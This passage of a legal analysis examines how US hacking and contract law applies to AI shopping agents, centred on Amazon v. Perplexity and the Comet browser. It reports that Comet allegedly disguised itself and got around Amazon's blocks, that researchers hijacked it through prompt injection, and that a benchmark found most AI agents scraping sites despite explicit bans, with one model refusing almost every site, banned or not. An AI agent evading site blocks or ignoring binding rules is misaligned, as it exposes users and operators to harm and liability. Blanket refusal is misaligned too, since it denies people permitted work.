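| *hiQ* | Public page | Members chose to make profiles public | Letter | Bot detection and blocking | Probably no violation |
| *Power Ventures*, before the letter | Account | Yes | None | None | No violation |
| *Power Ventures*, after the letter | Account | Yes | Letter | IP block, which Power evaded | Violation |
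| *Nosal II* | Company database | Yes, from a current employee | Firm canceled their logins | Password | Violation |
| *BrandTotal*, public pages | Public page | Not needed | Lawsuit | Limits on repeated visits | No violation |
| *BrandTotal*, older software | Account | Yes | Lawsuit | Google removed the extension from its store | Unauthorized access; loss left for trial |
| *BrandTotal*, bought or created accounts | Account | No real user involved | Lawsuit | Login | Unauthorized access; loss left for trial |
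| *BrandTotal*, contractors | Account | Yes | Lawsuit | Login, which contractors could pass | No violation |
| *BrandTotal*, UpVoice 2021 | Data already on the user's machine | Yes | Lawsuit | None that applied | No violation |

### Whether a letter can close a gate

The Supreme Court decided *Van Buren* five years after *Power Ventures*, and the later decision raises the question of whether a cease-and-desist letter can still end someone's authorization when their password continues to work.

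*Power Ventures* can be reconciled with *Van Buren* if a gate includes the operator's decision about whom to admit. On this reading, Facebook's login was the gate, and the letter closed it to Power. Van Buren had permission to use the database he misused, whereas Facebook had told Power to stay out. The footnote in *Van Buren* about written limits leaves room for this reading, and the Ninth Circuit adopted it in 2022, when Judge Berzon described both *Power Ventures* and *Nosal II* as cases in which the gate was "down", meaning closed.

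The other reading is that the gate was still open to Power because the passwords still worked. In *Van Buren*, Justice Barrett linked authorization to whether someone's credentials "allow him to proceed past a computer's access gate", and Power's did. Facebook was also willing to admit Power through Facebook Connect, so it was arguably objecting to how Power entered and what it did there. That looks more like the rule Van Buren himself broke than a denial of access. The Third Circuit's 2025 decision in *NRA Group*, in which judges looked for "code-based hacking", gives this reading some support, although it concerned employees rather than outsiders.

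The second reading cannot rest on the password alone, because a stolen password works too, and McKeown was surely right that the thief has no authorization. It depends on whether account holders can pass their permission on to someone else. If they can, the gate is up for a customer's agent because it is up for the customer. But if the operator admits only the account holder, the gate is down for the agent, and also for a spouse who logs in to print a boarding pass.

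The first reading has better support in the Ninth Circuit. But Berzon discussed *Power Ventures* only to explain why it did not help LinkedIn, so she did not have to decide whether a letter alone can make access unauthorized.

Trial judges there have continued to apply *Power Ventures*. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission "but without authorization by Amazon". Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* says her order extends the *Power Ventures* principle to AI agents. In July, Pattison and colleagues wrote that a standard was forming that requires a visitor to have permission from both the user and the platform. *Power Ventures* is somewhat narrower, because Graber found no violation before Facebook objected.

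When the Ninth Circuit set Chesney's order aside in August, it ruled only on access. The law firm ZwillGen points out in its *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) that the court did not decide whether Perplexity had authorization. Smith observed that the judges in *Power Ventures* had simply assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers. But he did not question their rule about letters, which trial courts in the circuit still have to follow.

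The Third Circuit may consider the same question in Ryanair's appeal, which also involves cease-and-desist letters and a login. Until other courts rule, the provider of a cloud-hosted agent is in much the same position as Power was in 2008. If it keeps accessing a site after receiving a cease-and-desist letter from the operator, its customers' consent probably won't protect it in the Ninth Circuit.

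## Amazon v. Perplexity: whether the user or the agent's maker enters the site

The cases about scrapers and borrowed passwords were mostly about permission. In Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit stopped at the earlier question of who had entered Amazon's computers. It was the first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The judges sided with Perplexity, but they relied on a description of how Comet works that Amazon has since challenged.

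### A year of warnings

Amazon and Perplexity were at odds before Comet existed. In November 2024, Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" feature placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), complained in *Demand to Cease and Desist* that this broke the terms of Amazon Prime and made it hard for customers to return products. He wrote that Perplexity had agreed to stop, and to keep AI agents out of the store until the two companies settled on terms.

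Perplexity released Comet in July 2025, at first only to subscribers who paid $200 a month, according to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026). Amazon noticed Comet's agent in early August and asked Perplexity's chief business officer, Dmitry Shevelenko, to make it identify itself. Perplexity refused. Amazon then added a security measure to keep the agent out, and Kaba wrote that Perplexity got around it within 24 hours with a new version of Comet. In September Amazon complained twice to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, who did not deny what Comet was doing. On October 2 Perplexity made the browser free for everyone.

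Much of the dispute concerned Comet's use of Chrome's user-agent string. According to PPC Land, Amazon argued in its complaint that other browsers with built-in agents send their own strings. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon first blocked the agent, and the Ninth Circuit did not decide who was right.

A distinctive user-agent string would have let Amazon recognize the agent and block it. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and limit them to the public parts of the site. So although Amazon presented its demand as one for transparency, the terms would have barred Comet from buying anything in a customer's account even if it had identified itself, unless Amazon made an exception.

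Kaba sent his letter on Friday, October 31, and gave Perplexity until 5 p.m. on Monday to comply. He cited *Power Ventures*, in which a similar letter had ended a company's permission to enter Facebook accounts. But he wrote that Perplexity had no authorization to use "disguised or obscured" agents, which is not quite the same as telling it to stay away. Schwarz, in *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, argues that Amazon allowed access on conditions, and that a dispute over those conditions belongs in contract law. A judge could also read the letter more strictly, because Kaba demanded that Perplexity respect whatever Amazon decided about agents in its store.

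Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4, 2025, under the CFAA and California's CDAFA. MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025) quotes Amazon's lawyers as writing that using "code rather than a lockpick" made the trespass no less unlawful. Perplexity had already accused Amazon of using its market dominance to stifle competition, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025).

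### The March injunction

Judge Maxine Chesney heard Amazon's request for a preliminary injunction on March 6, 2026. She said she was inclined to grant it but that it was a close call. In a short written order three days later, she followed *Power Ventures* and found that the customers' permission was not enough after Amazon told Perplexity to stop.

Before granting a preliminary injunction, a judge considers whether the company seeking it has a good chance of winning, whether it would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair, which side would be hurt more, and what serves the public. Chesney found irreparable harm because Perplexity had made clear that it would carry on unless a court stopped it. Perplexity argued that an injunction would make it lose its lead in AI shopping and a multimillion-dollar investment in Comet. She answered that Comet could still use the rest of the web,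 and that a company deserves little sympathy for losses from having to stop illegal conduct. In weighing the public interest, she gave more weight to protecting computers from unauthorized access than to consumer choice and innovation.

The injunction would have barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's site and required it to destroy the Amazon customer data it had collected this way. Chesney defined an agent as any program deployed through Comet that could act on other companies' websites "autonomously or semi-autonomously" for a user. Perplexity asked Chesney to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond, based on Perplexity's market valuation, but she refused.

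Comet never had to leave Amazon, however. Chesney delayed her order for a week so that Perplexity could seek help from the Ninth Circuit, and that court paused the order for the whole appeal before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

McCarthy (2026), in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, harshly criticized the order, complaining that Chesney never asked whether an agent is more like a browser or a human assistant with borrowed credentials, or whether making a purchase for a user differs from scraping data. He also thought *Power Ventures* was an imperfect match, because Power copied Facebook users' information into a competing service and used their contacts to advertise itself, whereas Comet's users are still shopping at Amazon.

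McCarthy accepts that Amazon has real interests in preventing fraud and knowing when software is using customers' accounts. But he thinks the larger issue is money, since Amazon earns revenue from product placement and advertisements that an agent can ignore. He wants courts to distinguish malicious automation from "disclosed, user-directed software". Users arguably directed Comet, but it did not disclose itself to Amazon, so even his proposed rule might not protect it.

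### Three components on two computers

EFF told the appeals court that Chesney had misunderstood Comet. Comet has three components, though it looks like a single agent. The browser and a program inside it called the Assistant run on the user's computer, while the AI system that directs the Assistant runs on Perplexity's servers. Only the browser exchanges messages with Amazon, and EFF says the user's password never reaches Perplexity.

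EFF also stressed that anyone can view most Amazon pages without logging in. This is true, but it doesn't help much with purchases, because the agent needs the customer's account to make them. Chesney's injunction covered only the protected parts of the site.

Given these facts, who enters Amazon's computers depends on the test applied. If the test is which machine sends the requests, the user enters. If it is who chooses the requests, the answer is less clear, because the user chooses the goal but Perplexity's model chooses most of the clicks. The two sides' arguments on appeal largely followed this distinction.

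### The arguments on appeal

Perplexity argued that the user enters the site. It said that under *Van Buren*, to "access" a computer means to gain entry to the system itself, and that no Perplexity computer had done so. The company compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at checkout without anyone saying that Apple has entered the store. Perplexity added that the Assistant is software with no intentions apart from those of the user who directs it.

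Amazon replied that Safari does not decide what to click, and argued that whoever supplies those decisions is responsible for the visit. Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. Amazon's brief called Comet "a textbook violation", according to *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot* (Konnath, 2026).

At the hearing in Seattle on June 11, Amazon's lawyer argued that if the user alone were accessing Amazon, the purchase would continue after Perplexity was disconnected from the user's computer. Instead, he said, "if you sever the connection between Perplexity and the user's computer, everything stops," according to Educated Guesswork's transcription.

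This shows that Perplexity contributes something essential to each purchase. But Amazon needed to show that Perplexity is the visitor, and many things are essential to a visit without being the visitor. Amazon's test would also give a strange result for an agent whose model runs entirely on the user's laptop. That agent would keep shopping after the connection was cut, so Amazon would lose, though it would presumably object to the agent just as much.

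Several organizations filed briefs for Perplexity. EFF argued that Congress was worried about break-ins when it wrote the statute, so much so that a 1984 House report treated the film *WarGames* as realistic. In EFF's view, Amazon was asking for a veto over the software people use to read its website. As an example of where this could lead, Educated Guesswork describes a site that forbids ad blockers in its terms, blocks a browser that has one built in, and then sues the browser's maker for hiding the browser's identity.

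The ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends press freedom, argued that Comet resembles tools journalists and researchers rely on. These tools mostly speed up things a person could do by hand. They quoted a judge who likened scraping to using a tape recorder instead of taking notes. The ruling that followed helps researchers whose software runs on volunteers' computers more than those who run scrapers from a university server, because a scraper on a server contacts the site from the researcher's own machine.

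The National Retail Federation, Airlines for America and two publishers' groups also filed briefs. Their members largely share Amazon's interest in choosing which software may use their sites. Airlines have fought online travel agencies over this for years, as Ryanair did with Booking.com. An agent that reads articles for a subscriber could cost a newspaper the advertising revenue from the visit.

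*Amazon, Perplexity case a test of ability to fit agentic AI* (Swift, 2026) reports that the judges asked whether doubts about such an old statute should favor Perplexity, and raised broader questions about an AI agent's intent.

### How the Ninth Circuit decided

The three judges ruled unanimously for Perplexity on August 4, 2026. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, wrote that neither *Power Ventures*, which Amazon favored, nor *BrandTotal*, which Perplexity favored, was a perfect fit.

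He began with the word "whoever" in the CFAA. He took his definition from the firearms chapter of the federal criminal code, but the general statute on how to read federal laws defines the word in almost the same way. "Whoever" covers people and companies, so the Assistant, as a tool, cannot itself "access" anything under the CFAA.

This does not clear Perplexity, because a company can use a tool to break in. Smith therefore asked whether Perplexity was using the Assistant to enter Amazon's servers. He concluded that the user was entering them, with the Assistant's help. Perplexity might receive screenshots and send back instructions, but he found that those activities "by themselves" did not amount to gaining entry.

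That is the central step in the opinion, but Smith gave it only a few sentences. He did not explain why sending the instructions that determine each click does not count as entry. He also did not separately discuss Amazon's argument that the user was not the *only* one accessing its computers. The statute does not obviously rule out two parties accessing a computer at once. If a thief reads out a safe's combination over the phone while an accomplice turns the dial, most people would hold both responsible, even though only the accomplice is in the room.

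Comet's case differs from that example because Amazon's customers are allowed to enter their own accounts, while the accomplice has no right to open the safe. Helping someone do what they are allowed to do is normally not a crime. Smith did not make this argument, since he did not reach the question of authorization, but it may be the best defense of his result.

As a fallback, Smith relied on lenity, the rule that courts read ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favor. He wrote that even if Amazon's reading were reasonable, it would be novel and far from the statute's purpose of preventing hacking. This second ground makes the ruling stronger than it would be if it rested on the argument about access alone. A later court that finds "access" hard to apply to agents could treat that difficulty as a reason to rule for the provider.

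The California claim fell with the federal one, because Smith again found that the user was the person entering.

### The weak evidence of harm

The court also rejected Chesney's findings on the other requirements for an injunction. Amazon had argued that Comet spoiled its customers' shopping, for example by missing the best price or delivery option. In an example from Kaba's letter, Comet doesn't offer to add a product to a delivery already on its way. Smith accepted that losing customers' goodwill can be irreparable harm, but he contrasted Amazon's claim with an earlier case in which customs officers had detained goods a company had already promised to new customers. Those customers would plainly blame the company, whereas someone who chose to shop with Comet might well blame Comet.

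Amazon's evidence on security was also weak. Amazon said several security researchers had confirmed that Comet was risky. In October 2025, researchers at the browser company Brave had published support for the general concern by disclosing ways to hijack Comet through prompt injection. Perplexity responded that Amazon's expert could not fully replicate the risks he described, and that Perplexity had dealt with them. Smith noted that only one of the risks in the expert's declaration involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon. He concluded that the evidence gave "some support" to Amazon's concern but not enough to justify an injunction.

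This judgment concerned one company's evidence and did not settle how dangerous shopping agents are. A site operator would have a much better argument if it could show a hijacked agent buying goods in its store. Even then, it would need a valid legal claim before a judge could consider an injunction.

With no likely violation to prevent, Smith found that the injunction would needlessly burden Perplexity and "impair consumer choice".

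### What the court left open

Smith carefully limited the ruling. He wrote that the court was not creating a new legal regime for agents and was considering the technology only as the parties' filings presented it. He did not decide tort claims or the rest of the CFAA's requirements, including authorization and "loss".

Smith added in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate its customers' visits through its terms of service. Wilson Sonsini cautions against reading too much into the decision, since contract, tort and intellectual-property claims remain available.

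Most importantly for other agents, Smith did not decide whether a provider could control its agent "in such a way as to gain entry" itself, and he gave no examples of such control. Commenting on McCarthy's account of the ruling, Eric Goldman predicts that courts will now look closely at everything a provider does to help its users, and will treat the provider as the visitor if it crosses what he calls an "invisible line". He expects inconsistent rulings and expensive lawsuits.

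Goldman compares Comet with software from RMG, a company Ticketmaster sued in 2007. The facts are murky, but as he understands them, RMG gave ticket brokers a program for buying scarce concert tickets and relayed their requests through its own network addresses so that Ticketmaster would not block them. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. RMG's customers chose to buy the tickets, as Comet's users choose what to buy, but RMG also relayed the requests, which could be one way for a software maker to enter a site itself.

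The ruling also puts users in an awkward position, because Smith invoked lenity partly to protect them from prosecution, yet named them as the people who access Amazon's computers. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) warns in its headline that users might violate hacking law even though their agent can't. The danger seems small for an ordinary shopper, since Amazon has given the customer a valid login, and under *Van Buren* merely breaking a rule about how to use it is probably not hacking. The risk would be greater if Amazon wrote to an individual customer to withdraw permission to use the account and the customer kept sending an agent in.

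*Appeals Court Agrees with EFF that Building a Web Browser Doesn’t Violate* (Crocker, 2026) praised the court's "commonsense technical interpretation" of the statute. McCarthy was also pleased, but noted that the judges had distinguished *Power Ventures* rather than overruled it.

### Kerr's alternative: whose errand is it?

The law professor Orin Kerr, whose work the Supreme Court cited in *Van Buren*, would focus on authorization instead of access in such cases. In *AI Agents and the CFAA*, written a week after the hearing, Kerr (2026) proposes that someone who uses another person's password is authorized if and only if they are acting as that person's agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf.

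Kerr set up a Gmail account for students' assignments, gave his assistant the password and asked her to collect the work. "Legally speaking, she was me," he writes. By contrast, a man named Rich paid an employee of one of LendingTree's customers for a password and used it for his own business. He was in the same position as someone who had stolen the password. The same principle applies to house keys. In a case Kerr cites, an employee who had a key to his boss's home to feed the pets became a trespasser when he used it to go in for another reason.

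This test would protect a purchase the user asked Comet to make, but not Perplexity's use of the same login to collect prices for its own business. It therefore reflects people's concerns about agents better than a test based on where the browser runs, and it would treat local and cloud-hosted agents alike. It would be hard to prove whose purpose a visit served, because an agent might complete the user's order and also keep a copy of the page to improve the provider's model.

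Kerr's test is also hard to reconcile with *Power Ventures*, which held that users' permission no longer authorized Power's access after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter. Only the full Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court could overrule that decision.

In the same Reason post, Kerr asks whether a shopping login is a "gate". Courts usually apply the idea to private areas, such as a police database or someone's messages. Many stores use accounts mainly to track customers or target advertisements. If that is all a login does, going past it may not be entry of the kind the CFAA forbids. Amazon's accounts hold addresses, payment details and past orders, so the argument seems weak for pages that show them. It is more promising for product pages, which look much the same whether or not a customer is signed in.

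### Back to the trial court

In a petition on August 18, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' power to set the terms on which "potentially destructive AI agents" enter secure systems (quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent*, 2026). Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon wanted the full court to take up the case and called Comet "uniquely reckless". The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

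Amazon then filed an amended complaint on September 21, accusing Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports Amazon's allegation that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted what the company had told the judges. She adds that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law. Judge Chesney does not appear to have ruled on the new complaint yet.

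The allegation is unproven, but it concerns the fact that mattered most on appeal. Smith adopted EFF's statement that Perplexity's servers never directly access Amazon's, and he limited his holding to the evidence before him. If Amazon shows that the statement was wrong, Chesney could reach a different result without contradicting the Ninth Circuit.

Which pages the servers had fetched would also matter. If they fetched only public product pages, *hiQ* would probably protect Perplexity, because nobody needs authorization to view a page open to everyone. If they fetched pages from inside a customer's account, Perplexity would look much more like Power Ventures.

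### The same purchase through a cloud-hosted agent

Suppose a user orders a box of printer paper from Amazon through an agent whose browser runs on the provider's servers. Amazon has already told the provider by letter to stay out of customers' accounts. The user types the same request as a Comet user would, and the model chooses the same clicks, but the provider's machine sends them to Amazon instead of the user's.

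| Question under the CFAA | Comet, as the Ninth Circuit described it | Cloud-hosted agent after a letter |
|---|---|---|
| Whose machine contacts Amazon? | The user's | The provider's |
| Who "accesses" Amazon's computers? | The user | Probably the provider |
| Is there authorization? | Not decided | Probably not, under *Power Ventures* |
| Does the visitor obtain information? | Not decided | Yes, if account pages reach the provider's server |
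| Is there a $5,000 loss? | Not decided | Depends on what Amazon spent responding to this agent |

The provider is a company, so "whoever" covers it. Its server signs in to the customer's account and receives the pages, which is close to the ordinary meaning of "gaining entry". A court would then have to decide whether the provider had authorization, a question Smith did not have to answer. In the Ninth Circuit, under *Power Ventures*, the cease-and-desist letter outweighs the customer's consent. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) also attributes the different outcome for Perplexity to Comet's traffic passing through the user's own machine.

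The provider could still argue that the customer is merely renting a browser on another computer. Companies already rent out remote desktops, and few people would say that these companies personally visit every site their customers open. The provider could also cite the Cablevision case, in which customers "made" the copies that a company's equipment recorded for them. Smith's worry about turning shoppers into accomplices applies equally here, since the customer has asked for the same box of paper.

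The remote-desktop comparison is strongest when the customer clicks and the server only passes the clicks along. It is weaker for an AI agent because the provider supplies both the machine and most of the decisions. A provider that also knows Amazon has told it to stay out cannot easily present itself as a neutral supplier of equipment. The rule of lenity might still protect the provider if a court finds "access" ambiguous in this setting, but that would be risky to rely on after *Power Ventures*.

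Some products combine the two designs. An agent might place orders through the user's own browser while the provider's server compares prices or checks an order's status in the background. A court would probably have to examine each kind of request separately, as the judge in *BrandTotal* did with different versions of one company's software. The provider could then be liable under the CFAA for checking an order's status from its server but not for placing the order through the user's browser.

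## When a site's terms of service bind the user, the agent or its maker

The Ninth Circuit's August ruling left Amazon free to regulate its customers' visits through its terms of service, and in its amended complaint against Perplexity, Amazon moved from hacking law to contract law. For a contract claim, Amazon has to show that the defendant agreed to its terms and broke them, but the court doesn't have to decide who "accessed" Amazon's computers. Agreement and breach are easiest to show against a customer, whom Amazon has little reason to sue, and much harder to show against the agent's maker.

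### How a web page becomes a contract

American courts sort online terms by how the user is supposed to accept them. With "clickwrap", the site shows its terms and the user ticks a box marked "I agree". With a "sign-in wrap", a notice near a button says that anyone who presses it accepts the linked terms. With "browsewrap", the terms sit behind a link, often at the bottom of the page, and the site treats the visit as agreement. Courts routinely enforce clickwrap and are reluctant to enforce browsewrap, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022). Sign-in wraps fall between the two, and much of the litigation concerns them.

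*Berman* concerned marketing websites that offered free items. *Poorly Executed “Sign-in-Wrap” Contract Formation Process Fails*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes how one visitor had to click a button that said "this is correct, continue!" to confirm a zip code the site had already filled in. Small gray text nearby referred to terms that included a promise to take disputes to arbitration. The judges found no contract. Under their test, as Mayer Brown (2022) summarizes it, a visitor who doesn't actually know the terms is bound only if the site gives reasonably conspicuous notice of them and the visitor does something that "unambiguously manifests" agreement. The gray text was not conspicuous enough, and clicking the button did not count as agreement because nothing told visitors that pressing "continue" meant accepting a contract.

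The Ninth Circuit applied the test strictly in *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), a case about a company that sells subscriptions to gym classes. The customer had gone through four web pages to subscribe. The judges held that the first two did not display the terms clearly enough and that she never unambiguously accepted them on the others. Fenwick's *That's a Wrap* lists the design faults, including small gray type away from the path a customer's eye would follow and a notice whose wording did not match the button. In April 2025, the court also rejected JustAnswer's sign-in wrap in *Godun v. JustAnswer*.

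ClassPass later won with a different screen. The heading made clear that the user was signing up, and the link to the terms was bold and underlined in its own paragraph, according to *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass’ TOS Formation* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog. A site that sues over an agent may therefore have to prove which screen a particular customer saw, perhaps years earlier.

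### What Amazon, eBay and Target require of agents

Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) define an agent as "any software or service that takes autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for someone else. The main rule bars agents from the store if they fail to identify themselves or to meet a list of technical requirements. An agent must:

- put the word "Agent" and its own name in the user-agent string of every request;
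- not hide what it is, for example by imitating the speed of human typing or by completing CAPTCHAs;
- answer truthfully if the site tries to find out whether it is a computer;
- not get around any measure that blocks or limits agents.

Amazon can also tell any agent to stay out, and can limit what agents do "at our sole discretion". ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*, a record kept by a service that tracks companies' terms, shows the same wording on August 11, 2026. This text does not match Cooley's summary, in which Amazon's terms confine agents to the public parts of the site. Under this wording, an agent that identifies itself may shop in a customer's account until Amazon objects.

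PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline* describes Amazon's separate rules for sellers. Sellers' agents must also identify themselves and leave immediately if Amazon asks.

eBay starts from a ban. Its user agreement already prohibited robots, scrapers and "other automated means" without eBay's permission. As Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents* shows by comparing the two versions, eBay then added examples, including "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review". The change took effect on February 20, 2026, according to PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI ‘Buy-For-Me’ Agents*. The reference to human review looks like an exception for agents that ask before they buy, but it probably isn't one. The examples only illustrate the ban, which still covers every automated tool that eBay has not approved.

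Target accepts agents and puts the risk on the customer. TechSpot reported that Target changed its terms in March 2026 so that purchases by an agent the customer has authorized are "considered transactions authorized by you". Futurism's *Damaged Goods* quotes the terms as also making customers "responsible for reviewing activity performed by your Agentic Commerce Agent". The clause was still there in August, when ConductAtlas (2026) captured the page.

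### The account holder

Amazon could probably show easily that a customer with an account agreed to some version of its terms. In *Wiseley v. Amazon* (2017), the Ninth Circuit held that the notices beside Amazon's registration and checkout buttons were clear enough to form a contract. The Conditions of Use also make customers responsible for "all activities that occur under your account or password", so a customer cannot easily avoid a claim by saying that the agent clicked the button.

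It may be harder to show that the customer agreed to the rules on agents. Amazon reserves the right to change its terms at any time, but in *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007) the Ninth Circuit held that posting new terms on a website does not bind existing customers who have no notice of them. Someone who opened an account in 2015 would not have seen a clause about agents when they signed up. Amazon could answer that a notice at each later checkout renewed the agreement, but if an agent checks out for the customer, the notice may be shown only to the agent.

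### The agent that clicks

The agent cannot be a party to a contract, so its click matters only if the law attributes it to someone else. Nearly every US state has adopted a uniform electronic transactions law that lets people form contracts through automated programs, even if nobody reviews the individual steps. If a user sends an agent to open an account and it clicks "I agree", the user has probably agreed. The answer is less clear if the user asked only for a price comparison and the agent accepted a site's terms along the way.

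The test for notice also fits agents poorly. Judges look at type size, color and position to decide whether a reasonable person would have noticed the text. An agent that reads the page's code can read pale gray type as easily as a headline, while its user may see neither. If courts treated users as knowing whatever their agents had read, the design faults in *Chabolla* would no longer matter, and even browsewrap could bind users.

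In *Cairo v. CrossMedia Services* (2005), a federal judge in California held Cairo, a search company, to the terms of a site that its robots had visited. The judge reasoned that repeated automated visits could be a basis for treating the company as knowing the terms. But Cairo was a business running its own robots, and a shopper who sends an agent once to each of a dozen stores has less chance to learn what each store's terms say.

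### How agents treat a site's rules

In *SCRAPEBENCH*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) tested whether agents follow rules against scraping. They collected the terms of service and robots.txt files of 1,895 of the most visited English-language websites and used an AI model to label them. The model's labels matched their own at least 97.9% of the time in a sample they checked by hand. They found explicit bans on automated collection at 1,626 of the sites.

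The researchers then asked agents built on six AI models to scrape each site's landing page. Each agent had a single tool for fetching pages, which it could use up to five times. Fetching any page other than the terms or robots.txt from a site with a ban counted as a violation. The researchers used eight versions of the request. The simplest didn't mention rules. Others included links to the site's rules, or their full text and a warning about breach of contract and the CFAA. One included an instruction to ignore the rules.

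| Model | Simple request | Links to the rules | Full text and legal warning | Told to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Near 0% | 14.2% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Near 0% | 41.5% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Near 0% | 16.6% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Near 0% | 4.7% | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3 Max | Near 0% | 7.6% | 13.8% | 1.7% |
| Grok 4.2 | 11% | 7.9% | 59.7% | 0.6% |

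The table shows the percentage of sites with a ban where each agent complied with it. Claude's 99.7% is less impressive given that, with the same instruction to "ignore the terms", it also refused at 98.5% of sites without a ban. That wording seems to have triggered a blanket refusal.

Depending on the model, agents that received links fetched the terms at 52% to 83% of the sites with a ban, and most fetched robots.txt almost every time. GPT-5.2 opened robots.txt at every site and the terms at 82.8% of them, but complied at only 14.2%. For most models, compliance rose sharply only when the request contained the full text. Most agents then stopped checking the live pages, so a false copy could mislead them.

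The researchers examined 1,260 violations to find out why agents broke the rules. The agent had given a reason in 535 of them. In 69.7% of those, the agent saw that robots.txt allowed scraping and disregarded the terms. In another 18.5%, it misread the terms as permission. It dismissed the terms as not legally binding in only 0.9%. An agent that checks only robots.txt would miss most bans, because 1,024 of the 1,626 sites with a ban (63%) state it only in their terms.

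Imperial and colleagues also gave 180 people a similar task, with a button to press if they wanted to scrape a site. When given the simple request, people chose not to scrape 48.9% of the sites that banned it, far more than the agents did. But they also chose not to scrape 38.9% of the sites without a ban, so most of their restraint was probably general caution.

A violation in this benchmark is not necessarily a breach of contract. An agent that fetches one public page without an account has at most encountered browsewrap, and a court could well find that no contract existed. The results would matter more if courts treated users as knowing what their agents have read, because users would then have to answer for rules that their agents had opened and misunderstood. Imperial and colleagues suggest requiring model suppliers to improve compliance, for example by putting the rules into the agent's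 standing instructions, since few users will paste in a site's terms themselves.

### The provider that never signed

Amazon's agent rules apply to anyone who might "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent" in its store. "Enable" describes Perplexity's role well, but a company does not become a party to a contract just because the terms mention it, so Amazon has to show that Perplexity agreed to them.

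Amazon's terms could bind Perplexity through the Amazon accounts that, according to Kaba, the company managed in 2024. Whoever opened those accounts presumably accepted the terms on Perplexity's behalf. Perplexity could answer that it used the accounts for a different product, before the May 2025 version of the Conditions of Use existed. A judge might also hesitate to apply terms accepted through such accounts to everything a company does, because almost any agent provider has bought something from Amazon.

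Perplexity also knew about the terms. According to Kaba's letter, Amazon explained its agent rules to the company in August 2025. Taking a benefit while knowing its conditions can count as accepting them, although knowledge alone does not. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighboring states, considered a company that searched a database every day and saw the owner's conditions each time. The judges compared the company to someone who regularly takes apples from a roadside stand, knowing the posted price, and refuses to pay.

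That reasoning requires the provider to take something from the site. The Ninth Circuit described the customer, rather than Perplexity, as the one who visits Amazon when using Comet. That fact defeated the hacking claim, and it also helps Perplexity argue that Amazon's terms don't bind it. The provider of a cloud-hosted agent fetches the pages itself, so it would find it much harder to deny using the site.

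Amazon may have a more direct argument from Perplexity's alleged promise in 2024 to keep agents out of the store until the two companies had a deal. Such a promise could be a contract independent of the site's terms. But a promise is normally enforceable only if the other side gave something in return, such as agreeing not to sue, and Kaba's letter doesn't mention anything Amazon gave.

### Contract claims against hiQ and Bright Data

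hiQ won the leading appeal on scraping and hacking law and still lost to LinkedIn on contract. It had accepted LinkedIn's user agreement, which prohibited scraping and fake profiles. In November 2022 Judge Edward Chen of the Northern District of California held that hiQ had broken the agreement by scraping and through contractors who created false profiles to view pages behind the login. He left for trial whether LinkedIn had given up its right to object to the scraping by knowing about it for years and doing nothing.

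In December 2022 the companies settled before trial by agreeing to a consent judgment, a court order whose terms both sides have negotiated. It awarded LinkedIn $500,000, permanently barred hiQ from scraping the site and required it to destroy the data and software it had used. hiQ also accepted that LinkedIn could establish liability under the CFAA for the visits behind the login. Because the parties agreed to this outcome, it doesn't bind other courts.

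*hiQ* supports enforcing a platform's ban on automated access against a company that has accepted its terms, but gives the platform little support against a company that has not. Pattison and colleagues read the case more broadly, as support for a platform's right to ban automated access in its terms.

Even a company that accepted a site's terms may be free to scrape it if the terms are badly drafted. Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data and scraping tools, had Facebook and Instagram accounts when Meta sued it. In January 2024 Judge Chen ruled that Bright Data had not broken Meta's terms by collecting public data while logged out. He read the terms as rules for people using their accounts, which a logged-out visitor was not doing. He also refused to read them as a lifetime ban on scraping by anyone who had ever had an account. Meta dropped the rest of the case a few weeks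 later and has since rewritten its terms to cover automated collection whether or not the visitor is logged in.

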